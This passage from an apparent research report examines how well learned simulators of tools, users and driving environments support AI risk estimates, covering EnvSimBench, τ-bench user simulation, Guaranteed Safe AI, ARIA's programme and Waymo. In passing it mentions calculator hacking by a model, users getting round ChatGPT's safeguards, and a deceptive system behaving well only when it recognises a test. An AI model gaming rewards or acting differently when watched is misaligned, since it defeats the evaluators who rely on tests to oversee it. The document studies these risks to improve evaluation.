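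The errors would also multiply. If the estimates at three successive forks were each off by a factor of 1.5 in the same direction, the estimate for the whole path would be off by a factor of 3.4, and the run of underestimates for GPT-5.4 suggests that errors do tend to go in the same direction. Checking the later forks would be harder than simulating them. At GPT-5.4's rate of calculator hacking, 700,000 real replies contain about 246 cases. A simulator could restart each of these a thousand times, but if one case in a hundred led to real harm, there would be only two or three real harmful outcomes to compare with the simulated ones.

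## Environments and users predicted by a trained model

A simulation that runs for many steps can use a copy of the real software to produce tool results. For services that cannot be copied, and for users, a trained model usually predicts the responses instead.

A world model is a trained model that takes the current state of an environment and an action, and predicts the next state. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) separates environments in which program code produces each response from those in which a neural network does. When the agent in the migration example issues a command to delete old addresses, a database program in a container removes the rows and reports how many there were. A world model instead generates the kind of report a database would probably give, such as "4,812 rows deleted", whether or not any rows exist.

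Using a trained model to predict an environment's responses makes it cheap to imitate almost any service, including ones that are too expensive or dangerous to test on. But Li, Jin and colleagues find that researchers have paid little attention to measuring how closely these environments match reality.

### Training on recorded transitions

To train a world model, developers let an agent act in the real environment and record each transition, meaning the state before an action, the action and the state after it. They then adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ to make its predictions as close as possible to the records:

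$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}d\big(F_\theta(s_i,a_i),\,s_i'\big)$$

Here $F_\theta(s_i,a_i)$ is the predicted next state, $s_i'$ is the recorded next state, and $d$ measures the difference between them. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) describes a small model of this kind and contrasts it with an agent that only imagines the effect of its next action.

To simulate a whole rollout, the program feeds each predicted state back into the model as the starting point for the next prediction, so that $\hat s_{t+1}=F_\theta(\hat s_t,a_t)$. If the model wrongly predicts at step 3 that a table has disappeared, the agent sees an error at step 4 and starts repairing damage that never happened. The compounding bound given earlier limits how far such errors can carry a rollout from reality. The model may also do worse late in a rollout than its one-step accuracy suggests, because it was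 trained only on predictions from real states and now starts from its own slightly wrong ones.

Researchers measure this drift by starting from a real state, replaying recorded actions and feeding the model only its own predictions, as *PatchWorld* (2026) does for text environments. *Rollback* (2026) applies the same test to a robot. On 64 recorded episodes of tabletop curling, adapting the world model to real data reduced the average error in its predicted images from 19.52 to 12.96, and the error fell in every episode. But the adaptation data included those 64 episodes, so the result shows only how well the model fits data it was trained on, a complaint Lewis also made about plant codes.

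One remedy is to restart the simulation often from real data. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes a training method that starts each simulated sequence from a recorded real state and runs it for one step at first, and later for up to 25. *From Word to World* (2025) reports how often sequences of actions generated inside a trained text model could also be carried out in the real environment. The rates were 91%, 92% and 96% in three well-structured environments. In a more open-ended one, the rate for a GPT-4o agent was 56%, but it rose to nearly 100% when the sequence began with real search results.

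A dynamic event tree can use this remedy whenever it branches from a saved state of the real software. The remedy helps less when the interesting part of an accident comes many steps after the branch. *From Word to World* also reports that consistency depends on how closely the agent's behaviour matches that in the training data. A new agent that behaves differently can therefore take the simulator outside its validated range.

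### Language models that imitate tools

Ruan and colleagues' ToolEmu (2024), in which a language model writes the tools' responses, was an early use of model-predicted environments in safety testing. Developers have since trained models specifically to simulate environments. One is *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which writes out a chain of reasoning before each response. Its developers say its simulations have high fidelity.

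The simulator's reasoning shows that it can use information about the test that a real search engine would not have. In search tasks, the simulator has the answer that the agent is looking for, and when the agent's query is unrelated, it checks that the invented search results do not give the answer away. Its reasoning also sometimes considers what the evaluator intends. If a simulated database has been told that the scenario is about data loss, its responses could make a loss more or less likely than it would be with a real database.

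Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, measured how often language models predict the effects of a tool correctly. They took 167 small simulated services, such as a fund manager's records or a login system, that exist as ordinary Python programs. Each test item went through these steps:

1. An AI agent used the service, and a program recorded the complete state before and after each call, along with the response.
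2. The model under test received the state before the call, the call itself and the program code of the tool.
3. It predicted the response and listed every change to the state.
4. A program applied those changes to the old state and compared the result with the recorded new state. Only an exact match counted.

The correct answers therefore came from running the code, and no AI model influenced them. In 100 of the benchmark's 400 items, the call changes nothing, either because it fails or because it only looks something up. In the other 300, it changes between one and twelve pieces of data. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for the seven models.

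| Model | New state, all 400 calls | New state, the 300 that change something | Same 300, with reasoning switched on | Response text, all 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 32.5 | 10.0 | 19.0 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.3 | 23.0 | 24.7 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.0 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 74.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.0 | 22.7 | 24.0 | 74.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.8 | 17.3 | 19.7 | 25.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 41.8 | 22.7 | 22.3 | 33.0 |
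| GLM-5 | 41.0 | 21.3 | 22.0 | 80.5 |

A simulator that always predicted "nothing changes" would score 25% across all 400 calls, so the overall scores are even weaker than they look. The low response scores of Claude and MiniMax are less serious, because these models often gave the right message but left out the formatting around it.

Accuracy fell quickly as the number of changes rose. On a larger set with 100 calls for each number of changes, the models got 53 to 81% of the calls with one change right, 22 to 39% of those with two, and 1 to 6% of those with five. Accuracy was higher with seven changes, at 6 to 24%, probably because some of the larger updates repeat a single pattern, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar.

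### Mistakes that matter for a risk estimate

Exact matching is a strict test because some tools write the current time into the record, and nobody can predict that value from the code. In one case Qwen found all five fields that a login check changes but failed because its predicted time was 34 seconds off. Liu, Hui and colleagues report that, for six of the models, 23 to 28% of the failed calls with three or more changes involved such values. Even if all these calls counted as correct, the best of the six would get only about 42% of calls of this size right.

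Many of the remaining errors would matter in an accident. When a call created a new record as a side effect and a model predicted the resulting state wrongly, it had left out the new record in 68 to 79% of cases. A simulator that tends to omit side effects could miss the log files that fill the disk in the migration example and cause the company to lose its last backup.

The models also refused calls that the real program accepted. One call submitted three valid wildlife observations. Gemini, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 wrongly rejected them for invalid latitudes, and DeepSeek rejected them as duplicates made within a minute, although they were more than eleven days apart. Such wrong refusals can hide harm, as with the imitation tools built from documentation in the Lark experiment.

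When GPT-5.4, Gemini, GLM-5 and DeepSeek predicted the wrong state for a larger update, each still predicted exactly the right response at least half the time. The agent reads only the response, so it continues as if the state were correct. The control program of a dynamic event tree reads the state, so it would apply its branching rules to the wrong values. In the migration, the alert depends on the number of deleted records, so a deletion that would trigger it in reality could fail to trigger it in the simulation.

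Training can improve these scores, though not by much so far. Liu, Hui and colleagues trained a model with only four billion parameters on 6,230 recorded calls from other services. It matched 45.3% of all states, more than any of the seven large models, but it matched only 2% on calls with five changes.

Every benchmark item supplied the true current state, so mistakes could not accumulate as they can in a real simulation. The best result on one-change calls was 81% correct. If errors were independent, a simulator with that accuracy would get five such calls in a row right only about 35% of the time. Every item also supplied the tool's code, which an analyst could simply run. A learned simulator is most useful where there is no code to run, but there it has less information than these models had. Liu, Hui and colleagues say that such environments need separate validation. OpenAI's imitated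 tools also needed the aids described earlier to become convincing.

### Language models that imitate users

A person has no code that an analyst can run, so simulated users depend entirely on prediction. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated users with people on 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a standard test for agents. In each task, a customer wants something from an airline or a shop, and an agent based on GPT-5.2 looks up and changes records. The test normally uses a language model as the customer. The researchers recruited 451 people in the United States to play the same customers with the same agent, three for each task, and then had 31 language models do the same.

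They summarised the results in an index from 0 to 100, the average of six equally weighted parts. Four parts compare how customers behave. For each feature of behaviour, such as the percentage of messages that contain a polite phrase, the score is

$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times100$$

where $M$ is the simulator's value and $H$ the value for people. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of about 48. Another part compares the agent's success rates at five levels of task difficulty, and the last compares the ratings that customers gave the agent afterwards. To find out what score to expect from a perfect simulator, the researchers compared groups of people with one another.

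| Part of the index | People compared with people | DeepSeek-V3.1, the best simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Style: length, politeness and variety of messages | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information: how much the customer gives, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification: questions, doubt and certainty | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors: emotion, accusations, changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Agent's success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 |
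| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| **Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** |

Style accounts for about 7 of the 16.7 points between 76.0 and 92.7, and the agent's success rates, which matter most for risk, account for less than one. The gap therefore does not directly measure the error in a risk estimate. Because the index weights all six parts equally, a simulator could score higher by matching people's punctuation and politeness more closely and still mislead an analyst about failures.

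The direct comparison of success rates is more useful. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people, more with most of the general-purpose simulators, and 77.8% with the most favourable one. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers create an "easy mode", because they give complete details at the start, stay polite and rarely push back. In one task a human customer identified himself with just a name and a postcode, while GPT-4o, playing the same customer, used full sentences and explained that it had forgotten the order number.

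Four models trained to imitate people did no better. The agent succeeded less often with them than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following the role-playing instructions.

### What an easy customer does to a branch probability

An event tree might have a fork for whether the agent completes the customer's request. The probability of failure at that fork is 36.4% with people and 22.2% with the most favourable simulator, which is too low by a factor of 1.6.

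A risk assessment usually needs the probability of a much rarer failure, and the study does not show how to correct a simulated estimate of it. If the simulated probability is 1%, multiplying it by 1.6 gives 1.6%. Doubling the odds of failure, as in the study, gives about 2%. Adding the difference of 14.2 percentage points gives 15.2%. All three corrections fit the τ-bench result exactly, because they agree at the one failure rate the researchers measured.

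A simulated user can also make failure look too unlikely at one fork and too likely at another, so no single correction factor can repair both errors. An agent is more likely to mistake a live database for a test one, as in the accident Antipov reported, if the person asking for help has not said which it is. A simulated colleague who supplies every detail at the start removes that risk. But real users stop some mistakes that simulated ones let through. When the agent called up the wrong reservation in one conversation, the human customer refused to confirm the change and twice wrote "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, in the same role, apologised and told the agent to go ahead and add three bags.

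Instructing the simulator to behave more like a person did not help. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. On 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human share of 11%, but it expressed too much doubt and showed even less emotion than before. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the error in the agent's success rates grew from 0.18 to 0.29.

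The study also shows that end states are hard to classify when people are involved. τ-bench checks whether the database ends up exactly as expected. Customers rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check as successful, and 33% of those that passed it as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of this disagreement comes from known faults in the test's tasks, and some may come from customers who did not notice an error in their records. A risk assessment would have to decide whether to define harm by the database check or by the customer's judgment.

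The participants were role-playing with no money at stake, so real customers who have missed a flight may differ from them too. The study used one agent for the human conversations. When the researchers repeated part of the work with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, the ranking of five simulators stayed largely the same, but this does not show how people would have behaved with that agent.

### Shared blind spots

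A learned simulator may also make the same errors as the system under test when both are language models, because they have probably learned from much of the same text. For example, an agent may run a command without predicting that this will delete linked records. If the simulator makes the same error, it will predict that the records survive, and the analyst will classify the run as harmless.

Suppose the agent makes a harmful mistake with probability $f$, and the simulator wrongly shows a share $m$ of those mistakes as harmless. The simulated risk is then $f(1-m)$. If the agent makes a harmful mistake in 2% of migrations and the simulator misses a tenth of these, the estimate is 1.8%. If it misses nine-tenths, the estimate is 0.2%, ten times too low. This second simulator could still be right about 98.2% of all migrations, so its average accuracy would not reveal the problem. An analyst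 needs to know how accurate the simulator is on the agent's mistakes. One way to measure this is to give it commands that caused damage in a container or a real accident and count how many it predicts to be harmless.

Nobody appears to have measured $m$ for an agent and its simulator, but there is some evidence that language models make the same mistakes. Gemini, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 come from three different companies, yet all three rejected the wildlife observations for the same false reason. In another item from EnvSimBench, four models recorded the same plausible status for a returned piece of equipment, although they had been given the tool's code, which did not contain that status. Liu, Hui and colleagues explain this as general knowledge overriding the code. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such agreement is.

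Using simulators from several companies is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems. Most of the general-purpose models that played customers made the agent look better than it was, so averaging their results would have kept the bias. Zhou and colleagues accept that agreement between simulators can show that a result does not depend on one model or prompt, but cannot show that it holds for people.

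Some systems deliberately use the same underlying network for the agent and the model that predicts the results of its actions. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) describes one in which agents learn from predicted results because running every experiment would take too long. The paper acknowledges that the predictions can deviate from what a real run would give. When they do, training still rewards whatever the predictor scores highly. This may be acceptable as a shortcut in training, but if an analyst used the same arrangement to estimate risk, the agent's own misconceptions would affect the estimate of whether its actions caused harm.

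AI judgement can also affect the human data that simulators are compared with. In the customer-service study, GPT-5 checked whether each participant had played the role properly, and the researchers kept only the conversations it accepted. In a trial on 51 conversations, it rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had found acceptable. If it tended to reject the people who wrote least like a language model, the human baseline would be closer to the simulators than real customers are. The published figures are not enough to tell whether it did.

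### Guaranteed Safe AI

One response to these problems is to use a world model that people can read and check. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to supply a quantitative guarantee of safety, made up of three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, including what its makers are unsure about.
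- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

For the migration, the world model would describe the database, the backup job and the alert. The specification could require that an intact copy of every record always exists. The verifier would then have to show that no script the agent is allowed to run can break this rule.

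The case for the proposal starts from the limits of testing. Testers may miss failures that users find at once, as when OpenAI examined ChatGPT for months before its release and users got around its safety measures within a day. Conditions also change after a test, and a deceptive system might behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later helped reduce the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

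They rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The examples in the right-hand column apply the scale to the migration.

| Level | World model | In the migration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Tests of the agent, with assumptions left unstated |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | A language model that writes the database's responses |
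| 2 | A machine-learned range of causal models, tested against models made by people | Many candidate explanations of how the backup job works, weighted by the evidence |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have audited completely | A written model of database, backups and alert that engineers have checked line by line |
| 4 | Models formally proved to be consistent with the laws of physics | A model of the server down to its hardware |
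| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world | A program that cannot issue a delete command, whatever the database replies |

The simulated tools and users in this section belong at level 1. A system can combine levels, with a stricter model for its software than for the people around it.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour can be both accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest listing the things a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the guarantee to hold for all of them. An analyst would then not need to estimate how soon the engineer notices the alert, which is the least reliable number in the earlier calculations. The model would allow for any delay, or for her never noticing, and the verifier would have to show that the data survive anyway. The proof fails if the backup job can overwrite the last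 intact copy, but it could succeed if the job never overwrites a copy made just before a migration. If no such redesign is possible, the analyst learns that a loss can happen but not how often.

### Whether anyone can build such a world model

The obvious objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. One of three replies from Dalrymple and colleagues is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by an appropriate amount. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, even a perfect proof guarantees a probability of only $(1-\epsilon)^n$ that the specification holds, which has the same form as the compounding bound. At $\epsilon=0.001$ and 100 steps, this is about 90%. The reply is sound, but the guarantee may be too weak to be useful for a long task in an open-ended setting.

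They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably must be operating in a world predictable enough to model. This argument applies to a system that causes a catastrophe by carrying out a plan, but not to the migration, where the agent destroys data because it misunderstands its surroundings. Even a system that plans an attack needs an accurate model of only one route to its goal, while a guarantee has to cover every route.

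Their remaining reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit. If nobody can model the world well enough to guarantee that a system meets a specification, they argue, then presumably nobody can ensure it by other means either. This is persuasive about guarantees given in advance. But a company can also let an agent work under supervision and learn from what happens. This requires no written model of its customers, though the company learns little about situations that have not yet come up.

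Another difficulty is that some specifications, such as "never gives harmful advice", are much harder to formalise than others, such as "no record is lost". Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. Producing the proofs was very laborious when they wrote, but they expected AI to take over much of that work.

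A proof does not make the world model accurate. In the terms used for plant codes, the verifier does the verification, but somebody still has to do the validation. A proof that the last backup survives for an hour is of no use if the model omits the clean-up job. AI systems can write world models for people to audit, but these can contain the same misconceptions as AI-written tool responses. The advantage of a world model is that an engineer can read it and notice that the clean-up job is missing.

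### What ARIA's programme has produced

The largest test of these ideas so far is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple originally directed at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA planned to combine scientific world models and mathematical proofs into a "gatekeeper", an AI system for understanding and reducing the risks of other AI agents. ARIA aimed to provide quantitative guarantees like those expected of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

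ARIA changed its plan as AI advanced faster than it had expected. It abandoned a competition to develop specialised AI for the programme because, as Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he now expected general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later also cancelled the next round of funding for physical applications, such as energy systems. According to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, events had disproved the assumption that developers might keep high-risk AI from general release.

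In May 2026 the programme's new director, Ammann, set out the revised thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann explained that ARIA had moved £18 million from machine learning to software tools for writing and checking proofs, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, and that cybersecurity would be the first application. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration had been a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

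Most of what ARIA had described by mid-2026 was groundwork. It had asked its theory teams for a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages others would use to write world models, specifications and proofs, and the tools were still under development. The most concrete work on a world model was about pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes they described. Neither this work nor the firewall simulates how AI agents fail in use.

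The change of direction suits formal proof, because a firewall processes data according to exact rules and an accurate world model of it is therefore feasible. Ammann writes that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to audit carefully. For a supply chain, those assumptions include how suppliers, hospitals and transport companies behave, and a proof cannot confirm them.

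## Driving simulators and road data

Developers of self-driving cars have come closest to a validated simulator of an AI system's surroundings. A car moves according to known physics and records its surroundings, so developers can compare a simulated drive with a real one. These comparisons support some parts of a driving simulator fairly well, but they give much less support to its model of other people and to any estimated crash rate that depends on that model.

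### The parts of a driving simulator

A driving simulator has four main parts. The vehicle dynamics model calculates how the car moves when the driving software steers or brakes. The sensor model produces the camera images and lidar readings (distances measured with laser pulses) that the software receives. The traffic model moves the other cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The scenario generator chooses the road, the weather and the starting positions. The simulator usually runs the real driving software, just as a sandbox runs the real agent.

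Vehicle dynamics is the easiest part to trust. A car that travels at speed $v$ and starts to brake after a delay $t_r$ stops within a distance

$$d=v\,t_r+\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ the grip between tyres and road. At 30 metres per second (about 67 miles per hour) and with a delay of half a second, the car needs about 80 metres on a dry road with $\mu=0.7$ and about 130 metres on a wet one with $\mu=0.4$. The laws of motion supply the equation, and engineers measure $\mu$ on a test track. It plays the same role as the heat transfer coefficient in a plant code.

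Sensors also follow physical laws, but the scene in front of them is hard to describe. The strength of a lidar echo depends on the surface that reflects it, so an exact simulation would need the properties of every surface in the scene, including wet signs and dirty bumpers.

Equations of this kind do not describe how other drivers behave. Whether another driver lets the car merge depends on how much of a hurry they are in and what they expect the car to do. Developers therefore fit statistical models to recorded traffic or train neural networks on it. When a situation differs from the recordings, no law like conservation of energy limits the models' error. The simulated control-room crews in nuclear PRA have the same weakness.

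*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* covers 235 studies, 76% of which try to narrow the gap between simulation and reality, mostly by making scenarios, road users or sensor data more realistic. Only 61 of the 235 report more than one kind of measurement, such as sensor accuracy and crashes. A study that measures only how real the images look cannot show whether the car would crash in the same situations in simulation as on the road.

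### Replayed drives

The simplest check is to feed new software the sensor recordings from a past drive and compare its decisions with what happened. The other road users behave exactly as they did on the real drive, but they cannot react to anything the new software does.

Suppose that in the recording a second car follows 20 metres behind the first, and both travel at 15 metres per second. In the replay, the new software slows the first car to 10 metres per second. The recorded follower keeps its speed and hits the first car four seconds later. This collision is a false alarm, because a real driver would probably have braked. The opposite error, false confidence, is more dangerous. A driver who gave way to the recorded car will give way again in the replay, even if the new software approaches so hesitantly that the driver would really have gone first.

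Replay therefore tests the software's perception well but is a poor test of anything that depends on how other people respond. To test that, developers have to replace the recorded road users with simulated ones that react, so they need a traffic model again.

### Matched tests with a small car

A matched test runs the same situation in simulation and in reality. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this with a small model car that carried a camera and a depth sensor. The car drove around fixed obstacles on indoor tracks while infrared cameras measured its position 100 times a second. The researchers ran hundreds of tests in four set-ups, with the same track layouts and obstacle positions in each.

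| Set-up | Car | Sensor data |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real | Simulated |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real, with virtual obstacles added |
| Real world | Real | Real |

Changing one part of the simulation at a time shows which part causes a difference from the real car. Full simulation understated how much the real car's behaviour varied, because the simulated car moved too perfectly. Putting a real car into the simulation corrected the motion but not the software's sensor input. Errors in that input changed the car's behaviour more than errors in motion did. Mixed reality reproduced the real car's failures best.

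Lambertenghi and colleagues tested both a neural network that turned images directly into steering commands and a system with separate perception, planning and control. But their car is like a small test rig for a reactor, and a result from an indoor track four to six metres across may not hold for a full-size car on a freeway. The study also included no other drivers, so it provides no evidence about traffic models.

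### Reconstructed crashes

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has simulated how its cars would have handled real fatal crashes. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, studied Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo ran an early driverless service. The method had four steps, which Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) outlines:

1. The team collected information on every fatal crash in Chandler from 2008 to 2017.
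2. They excluded crashes in situations that a Waymo car would not have faced, for instance on roads outside its service.
3. They reconstructed the movements of the people and vehicles in each remaining crash.
4. They put a simulated Waymo car in the place of one of the vehicles and ran the events again.

This left 72 crashes, 20 of which involved a pedestrian or cyclist, according to Claims Journal (2021). In 52 simulations, the Waymo car replaced the vehicle that had started the crash, and it avoided the crash every time. In the other simulations, it had to respond to someone else's mistake, and 9to5Google reports that it avoided 82% of those crashes without hard braking or urgent evasive action. The only crashes it could neither avoid nor make less severe were those in which another vehicle struck it from behind.

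The 52 successes are less impressive than they sound, because many fatal crashes begin with a driver who speeds or runs a red light, and a car programmed to obey traffic laws does neither. Even at face value, 52 out of 52 shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate in such cases is below about 6%.

Nobody can check the simulated outcomes against real ones, because the Waymo car was not in the actual crashes. Physical evidence such as damage and skid marks can confirm the reconstruction up to the impact, but the simulated outcome depends on how the other driver would have reacted to a car that behaved differently.

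The choice of crashes also limits the Chandler study. It covers only fatal crashes, which are situations that human drivers failed to handle, so it omits every situation that people handle easily and driving software gets wrong. The study is therefore fair evidence that Waymo's software would prevent some human errors, but it provides almost no evidence about errors the software itself would make.

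### Lifelike traffic and generated scenes

One way to measure how lifelike simulated traffic is begins with a recorded scene. A program keeps the first second, simulates the next few seconds many times, and estimates how probable the simulator considered what the real drivers did. If $q_i$ is that probability in scene $i$, the score over $N$ scenes is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q_i$$

A simulator scores well if it gives high probability to what people usually do. Suppose real drivers cut in dangerously in one scene out of 10,000 and simulated drivers do so in one out of 1,000,000. The simulated risk from these manoeuvres would be a hundred times too low, but the score would be less than 0.0005 below that of a perfect simulator. A developer choosing between traffic models by this score would hardly notice the error.

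Waymo's latest simulator, the World Model, generates whole scenes as well as traffic. Waymo (2026) built it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, and trained it further to produce camera and lidar data. An engineer can send the car down a different route from the one it drove, move other road users, or describe new weather in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant.

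Older methods that only reconstruct a recording break down when the simulated route strays too far from the real one. Waymo says its World Model keeps such scenes realistic by filling in what the cameras never saw. These additions are predictions, and Waymo's announcement gives no measurements of their accuracy. Waymo does acknowledge that quality is harder to maintain in longer simulations and that simulations made from real footage are the most factual.

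These limits matter less for finding failures than for estimating how often they occur. Waymo presents the model as a way to prepare its cars for rare events.

### What regulators require

The EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, include a detailed procedure for judging simulators. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires a manufacturer that relies on simulation to:

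- store each version that produced data for the approval, and trace every result to its version;
- state what the simulation is for, what it assumes and where its limits lie;
- show that the people who validate and use it have the necessary skills;
- check the code for errors, estimate its numerical error, and identify the inputs that most affect the results;
- compare it with reality, for instance on detection rates, speeds or the moment when braking begins;
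- estimate how uncertainty in the inputs, the settings and the structure of the model affects the results, and add safety margins.

The approval authority assesses the documents and may carry out physical tests of the complete simulator. These steps closely resemble the nuclear CSAU method, and both freeze the simulator version and add a margin. Here, however, the manufacturer chooses the required accuracy and must justify the choice.

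One requirement is that the manufacturer's validation scenarios be sufficient to ensure that the simulator performs the same way in other scenarios, which is more than testing can establish. TRAC's developers could not have met this requirement, because the code's error changed direction between small rigs and a full-size one.

The UN's newer regulations build on guidelines for automated driving requirements and test methods that its vehicle forum endorsed in November 2024, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the forum adopted the regulations in June 2026. Manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria. They must also make a safety case, which the law firm Sidley's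 *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument from evidence, in place of a single pass mark. One of the two legal texts, UN Regulation 185, is still pending. According to United Nations (2026), it will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of 30 July.

Regulation 185 puts more weight than the EU procedure on coverage, meaning how many of the situations a car may encounter are included in the tests. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, which sells test software, quotes a clause under which assessors judge the combined coverage of virtual, track and road tests, so strong road data can make up for a weak simulation. The manufacturer again sets the targets and has to defend them.

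Both systems continue to apply after approval. In the EU, a manufacturer must report serious crashes without delay, and must show every year that its cars' performance on the road is consistent with the assessment made before release. If simulation contributed to that assessment, the yearly report is a partial check on the simulator. Nuclear regulators have no equivalent check for core damage, because it almost never happens.

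### What 270 million miles can show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's finding that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The match with the 82% figure from the Chandler simulations is a coincidence.

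If human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the distance Waymo's cars drove, an 82% reduction would be 180 crashes. Chance gives a count of 180 a standard deviation of about 13, so the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 79% to 85%. This calculation uses no simulator. The human figure is a larger source of doubt, because people do not report every minor crash and analysts have to match the roads being compared. Waymo also did the analysis itself.

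Deaths are much rarer. If a fleet covered 270 million miles without a fatal crash, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its death rate is below about 1.1 per 100 million miles. American drivers have slightly more than one death per 100 million miles, so this record would only just show that the fleet is no worse than average. It is also unclear how much of the earlier distance still counts after each substantial change to the software.

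The same exposure could validate a simulator if its developers fixed their forecasts in advance. Waymo's total was nearly 200 million miles in February, so the fleet has been adding roughly three million miles a week. If a simulator predicts one emergency stop per 10,000 miles, a week of driving should produce about 300, enough to detect a 12% error in the prediction. At the same mileage, collecting 300 cases of an event that happens once in 10 million miles would take about 19 years. Developers can therefore quickly check a simulator's predictions of frequent minor events, but they have to assume that if those are right, its predictions of rare severe events are right too.

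### The construction-zone failures

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes two incidents that led to the ban. Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions at the construction site. The company then paused freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered it (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). It was the second such halt in California that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

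No public information shows whether Waymo had simulated closures like this one. It may not have done so, it may have simulated them with cones that the software recognised more easily than real ones, or it may have seen the failure in simulation but underestimated how often it would occur. The remedies would be, respectively, more scenarios, better sensor simulation and better data on how often cars meet roadworks.

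The department said that the incursions continued despite corrective actions. Waymo therefore knew about this kind of failure by the time of the later ones, so variation among closures is a more plausible explanation for them than a complete blind spot. If ten features describe a closure, such as the spacing of the cones or the position of the trucks, and each can take four forms, there are more than a million possible closures. A manufacturer could test a thousand of them and truthfully report that it had covered construction zones. Waymo's World Model can presumably generate traffic cones if it can generate an elephant, but someone still has to decide which arrangements to test and how much weight to give each.

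The crash record could not have given much warning, because a car that drives into a work zone without hurting anyone is not counted as an injury crash. Freeway closures also probably account for a tiny share of the 270 million miles. The 82% and the ban are therefore compatible. The department acted on a hazard that had not yet hurt anyone, and an end state defined only by injuries would not have included it.

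### What other AI agents have in common with cars

Driving is a bounded task. Waymo decides where its cars may go and could withdraw them from every freeway within days. A company can set similar limits on an agent that migrates databases, but not on a general-purpose agent with unrestricted internet access.

A copied database is easier to simulate than a car's motion, but physics limits what people on the road can do. Tyre grip keeps a car within about 3.5 metres, after one second, of where steady motion would have taken it, however erratically the driver behaves, so a simulator can allow for everything the driver might do in that second. There is no comparable limit on the next message an AI system might receive from a colleague or an attacker.

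Developers can record every command their agents run, and OpenAI had 1.3 million conversations for its forecasts, but this exposure has no common unit and no human baseline. A mile on a given type of road is much the same for any driver, whereas one agent task can be a spelling correction and the next a change to a payroll system. Police and insurers have recorded human crashes for decades, but nobody keeps comparable statistics on how often engineers destroy their employers' data.

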